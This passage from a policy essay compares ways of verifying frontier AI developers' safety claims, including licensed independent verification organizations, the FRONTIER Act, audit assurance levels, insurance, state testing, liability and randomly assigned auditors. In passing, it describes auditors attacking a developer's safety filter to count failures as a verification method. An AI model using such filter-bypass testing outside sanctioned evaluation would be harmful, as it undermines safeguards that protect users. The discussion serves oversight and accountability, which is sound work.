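| Deep-access audits | The developer, under standard terms meant to prevent shopping around | Usually the developer | More at each level of assurance | The auditor, if an accrediting body can expel it |
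| Mandatory insurance | The insurer, but the developer picks the insurer | The developer, through its premium | Whatever the insurer demands before selling cover | The insurer, up to the policy limit |
| Government testing | The government | Taxpayers | What the law compels or the developer allows | Nobody financially, though officials may lose their jobs |

The developer still chooses somebody in every design except government testing.

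### Private regulators with a license

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments license private companies to regulate AI. For a bank that uses AI to approve payments, the government would set the result it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent payments. To get a license, a private regulator would have to show that its methods achieve this result. The bank would have to hire a licensed regulator, and the government would audit the regulators.

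Hadfield and Clark think legislators struggle to turn goals into technical requirements. Industry bodies can write the requirements, but then companies make choices about values that voters should control. In a regulatory market, government is meant to set the goals while specialists compete to invent better ways of meeting them. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies these specialists would check.

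Fathom, a nonprofit, has campaigned for a similar system and calls the private bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, developers opt in, whereas Hadfield and Clark would require them to buy the service. Developers who opt in would get a legal benefit, which Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* describes as a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume a certified company had taken extra care unless the other side showed otherwise. Fathom says philanthropists fund it and that it takes no money from corporations.

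AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law & AI has republished, describes how far these ideas have got:

| Place | What the law or bill does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain a licensed IVO | Introduced in July 2026, not passed |
| California | SB 813 would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited body's standards | Failed in the 2026 session |
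| Connecticut | A pilot lets the consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully shielding them | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| Virginia | A state commission is to study the model | Study ordered |

The House sent the federal FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee session on it in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Congress has been slow with AI bills in general. Saxena reported on September 17 that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

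### What an IVO would have to decide

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an annual compliance audit of whether a large developer follows its own published safety framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether the framework is good enough. A developer that promised to block 60% of requests for help with a weapon, and did so, could pass the compliance audit but fail the IVO's assessment.

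*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom op-ed in the Washington Examiner, compares independent verification to a crash test. That is a little generous to the FRONTIER Act, which defines an assessment as a review of the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. How often an independent verification organization tested the AI system itself would depend on the testing plan it submitted to get its license and on regulations that nobody has written yet.

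The bill deals well with the problem of hidden results. Bond issuers could hide ratings they disliked, but an IVO would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It would also have to give the IVO access to the staff, systems and unredacted records the IVO reasonably needed, and the IVO would have to report any material limit on that access.

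The standard itself is harder to apply. A model passes if its expected benefits exceed its expected losses from catastrophe. Suppose a model's expected benefits are $50 billion, and it could contribute to a disaster costing $5 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 0.5%, the expected loss is $25 billion and the model passes. At 2%, the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree about whether the chance is 0.5% or 2%, and a developer would have reason to hire the more optimistic one.

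### Choosing and paying the judge

The main objection to IVOs is that developers would typically select and pay the bodies that certify them, so a strict verifier risks losing clients, as the AI Frontiers essay argues. People in the industry share this concern. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN says that a "pay-for-play business" will always look partial, and wants accreditors to supervise the auditors. Shea Brown, who runs an AI assurance firm, says clients "can't really tell who's legitimate."

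Supporters reply that the risk of losing its license would push an IVO to do careful work. Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act because IVOs would compete to improve their methods, and the government could revoke an IVO's license if its work failed in practice. Under the bill, an IVO would lose its license if models it had verified turned out not to control catastrophic risk acceptably. It could keep the license by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored, which gives it a good reason to record the problems it finds.

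An independent verification organization (IVO) has a stronger incentive to be honest when a wrong verdict is more likely to be discovered. Suppose an IVO earns $5 million from a developer that will leave if it gets a bad report, and the IVO would lose a license worth $50 million in future business if it were caught giving a wrong verdict. If the chance of discovery is 2%, leniency costs the IVO an average of $1 million but lets it keep the $5 million. Now suppose the government has a second IVO repeat one assessment in five, and a repeat exposes a wrong verdict 80% of the time. The chance of discovery rises to about 18% and the average cost of leniency to $8.8 million, so the IVO does better by being honest.

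The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department's new under secretary for AI security order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. But the bill does not require any repeat assessments, and without them an IVO's risk of losing its license would depend mostly on accidents.

An IVO that reached a wrong verdict would risk little beyond its license. The bill makes IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim proves by "clear and convincing evidence" that willful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so an IVO could not be sued for mere carelessness. There is a case for immunity, because Fathom's interviews with evaluators suggest that open-ended liability keeps firms out of the field, and an audit firm could not pay for a trillion-dollar disaster anyway. But it could pay for a small one, and a cap on damages would have encouraged care without bankrupting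 firms that made mistakes.

The bill also sets different independence rules for the two kinds of auditor. A developer may not tie a compliance auditor's pay to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. For IVOs, the bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules to the under secretary, who could make them stricter or weaker than those for compliance auditors. The under secretary would have to find each IVO independent of the AI industry before licensing it, and Congress's own auditors would report every year on whether the IVOs were independent in practice.

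### How much an auditor needs to see

An independent auditor who sees only what the developer wants to show may still give a worthless verdict. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper that accompanied AVERI's launch, therefore sort audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust:

| AI Assurance Level | What supports the verdict | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
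| 1 | Largely information from the company, mainly about a particular system | A baseline for all frontier developers, equal to the best current practice |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Evidence on the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
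| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The evidence behind a certificate could include a model's internals, its training process, records of how the company used its computing power, board papers and interviews with staff. Suppose a developer claims that a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests. An auditor with basic access could attack the filter and count the failures, but might have to trust that customers get the same filter. With access to deployment records and engineers, the auditor could check that too. Brundage and colleagues think researchers have not yet developed the methods needed to rule out doctored records.

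A level printed on the certificate would help buyers who can't judge an audit's methods. A buyer who saw "Level 1" on one certificate and "Level 2" on another would at least know that the audits differed, provided somebody policed the labels.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security and its internal use of models, because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. They also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change. Under that rule, an audit of Fable 5.1 might have expired as soon as customers moved to 5.2, unless the auditor had checked that its conclusions still held.

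To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between jobs at a developer and an auditor. They also propose standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a favorable auditor. A nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB, the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They discuss the risks of letting the audited company pay, as well as alternatives, and call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

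AVERI's own backers include AIUC, which insures AI agents. Two of the paper's authors work at AIUC, and others work for METR, Fathom and UL Solutions, all of which could gain influence or business if audits became normal. The paper also recommends that governments buying from frontier developers insist on explicit insurance for AI risks, which would suit an AI insurer. These interests don't make the proposals wrong, and the paper notes that its contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it, but readers should take the interests into account when judging the proposals.

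### Making somebody bet on the verdict

The AI Frontiers essay proposes that an insurer replace the developer's chosen certifier, which keeps its fee even if it passes a dangerous model. If the law required developers to carry liability insurance, the insurer would assess the risk with its own capital at stake, because it might have to pay for the damage if it underpriced a dangerous model.

Insurers already regulate other industries in this way. According to a post from the Institute for Law & AI, an insurer that reduces risks can charge lower premiums and win customers, and once it has sold a policy, it saves money on every accident it prevents. For example, car insurers pay for safety training and install devices that record how people drive.

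Car insurers can estimate risk from thousands of crashes a year, but nobody has a loss history for AI catastrophes. Suppose five developers have each run frontier models for six years without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, those 30 developer-years are compatible with an annual risk per developer of anything up to about 10%. A fair annual premium for $10 billion of cover could be anywhere from close to zero to close to $1 billion. To show from experience alone that the risk was below 0.1%, an insurer would need 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, and the models would have changed completely in the meantime.

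Insurers can use judgment and testing when they lack past claims data, as they presumably do for satellites and new drugs, but they have to be able to examine the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards they describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had not developed a way to verify customers' security. Some insurers have decided to avoid AI. Tech Policy Press reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes made by agents and chatbots.

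An insurer can reward care only if it can tell careful developers from careless ones. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 billion loss each year and a careless one has a 0.5% chance. An insurer that could tell them apart would charge $10 million and $50 million, so care would save a developer $40 million a year. An insurer that couldn't would charge both $30 million. In Akerlof's market the careful developer would leave. A legal requirement to insure would keep it in the market but wouldn't reward its care.

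Insurers also have less reason to be careful when losses are rare. An underwriter who charges far too little to cover a 0.5% annual risk has a 95% chance of going ten years without a claim, and would probably earn a bonus every year. A developer that can choose its insurer will choose this one. This adds to the problem of policy limits, so insurance will probably do less to prevent catastrophes than to prevent accidents common enough to ruin a careless insurer.

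AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes raising more money for the worst cases through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes. Investors would put money into a separate fund, and the developer would pay them regular interest. If a defined disaster happened, the investors would lose their money, which would go toward the damage. The interest rate they required would also give the public a rough price for the risk, though investors have no more loss history than insurers do.

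The other proposal is to make developers share liability for one another's disasters. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests they might then insure each other through a mutual fund, as many of the largest American law firms do. Rival developers understand the technology better than any insurer and would have a financial reason to inspect one another's safeguards. They would also have a reason to keep newcomers out of the fund, and competition authorities might object to such close cooperation.

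### Testing by the state

A government tester does not lose a client by failing a model. The UK's AI Security Institute has found serious faults that customers were unlikely to find. In June 2026, a US House committee advanced a bill that would establish the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in law and authorize its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

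Public testers have other weaknesses. Where access is voluntary, a developer can withdraw it from a tester it dislikes. Governments may also struggle to hire experts whom developers can pay far more, which is part of Hadfield and Clark's case for private regulators. An official also loses no money by clearing a dangerous model, but will quickly face complaints from the developer for blocking a safe one.

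A test also matters more if somebody can act on the result. Duflo and colleagues' audits in Gujarat reduced pollution mainly at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was ready to punish. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model. Fathom also wants the government to have milder tools, so that it can make a developer close a gap before a catastrophe is imminent.

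### Liability for saying it is safe

Governments can also leave the testing to developers and penalize them for false claims. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish a report with each new model, including the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. A developer that knowingly misled readers of this report could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The five American cases against AI sellers described earlier brought in $593,000 altogether, which is less than the maximum penalty for one day.

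The word "knowingly" creates a gap, because a developer that has not looked for a fault cannot knowingly deny it. The bill narrows the gap by requiring large developers to have and follow a framework for assessing risks. A developer could still choose an easy test and report the result truthfully, so somebody would have to judge whether the test was good enough.

Ordinary liability for harm does not depend on what a developer knew or said in its report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a California policy report, argues that liability rises automatically with the risk. It also argues that liability lets developers choose their own safeguards, and they often know the cheapest way to reduce the risk. Customers can agree with a developer on who pays for what, but third parties can't, so the comments would not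 let such contracts change a developer's liability to third parties.

Liability has limits as a deterrent, because a company cannot pay out more than it has and a victim may be unable to trace the harm to a model. Certificates can weaken it further. If California had passed SB 813, a developer with an uninformative certificate might have escaped lawsuits whose threat would otherwise have made it careful. A rebuttable presumption in the developer's favor is safer, because a victim could still win by showing that the auditor had tested nothing.

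### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that under the bill, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

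The evaluators would need no license. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that they could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." The rule on payment would not prevent this, because an evaluator could receive the same fee for any report and still know that only a favorable one would get it hired again. Without a license requirement, it also could not lose a license for a lax audit.

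A bad report would also have less effect than under the FRONTIER Act. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale.

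One reason to involve a court is that a government could abuse the power to shut down a company's product. But a court can guard against that without evaluators certifying themselves. Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act's on developers' security, escaped models and automated AI research, but the draft would override some state laws on outside evaluation. Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part, calling its wording "not precise enough," and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. The missing license is odd because Anthropic co-founder Clark had argued in print for licensed regulators.

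### Drawing auditors by lot

Most of these designs could use methods from the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors who were assigned at random and paid from a common pool filed far fewer false reports. Frontier developers could pay into a fund according to their revenue. An official would randomly assign each developer an auditor from a list of qualified firms, and the fund would pay the auditor a fixed fee. A second firm would repeat some of the tests without warning.

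Suppose six developers each need an audit, and one of the four qualified audit firms is lenient. If the developers choose their auditors, all six may hire the lenient firm, and the other three will be tempted to copy it. If an official assigns the auditors at random, the lenient firm will get one or two of the six audits on average, and the others would gain no work by becoming lenient.

The FRONTIER Act already provides for licensed IVOs and repeat assessments, so it would need only a small change to its rule that each developer retain an IVO itself. A pool could also supply inspectors to insurers. Every insurer would then see the same report on a developer, and a developer could not get cheaper cover by finding an insurer that asked fewer questions.

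This would be harder to try in frontier AI than in Gujarat, where 473 plants took part. Few firms can test a frontier model, and one that is good at biology may know little about hacking, so the official might have to draw a separate specialist for each risk. Developers would object to revealing their most valuable secrets to a firm they had not chosen. The FRONTIER Act's security rules, such as limits on copying, would partly address that objection.

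Repeat tests also work better for claims that can be measured. Two teams can attack the same filter and compare how long they take to get through, but they can't measure whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks. Drawing lots also wouldn't reduce the millions of trials an honest auditor needs to rule out a rare failure.
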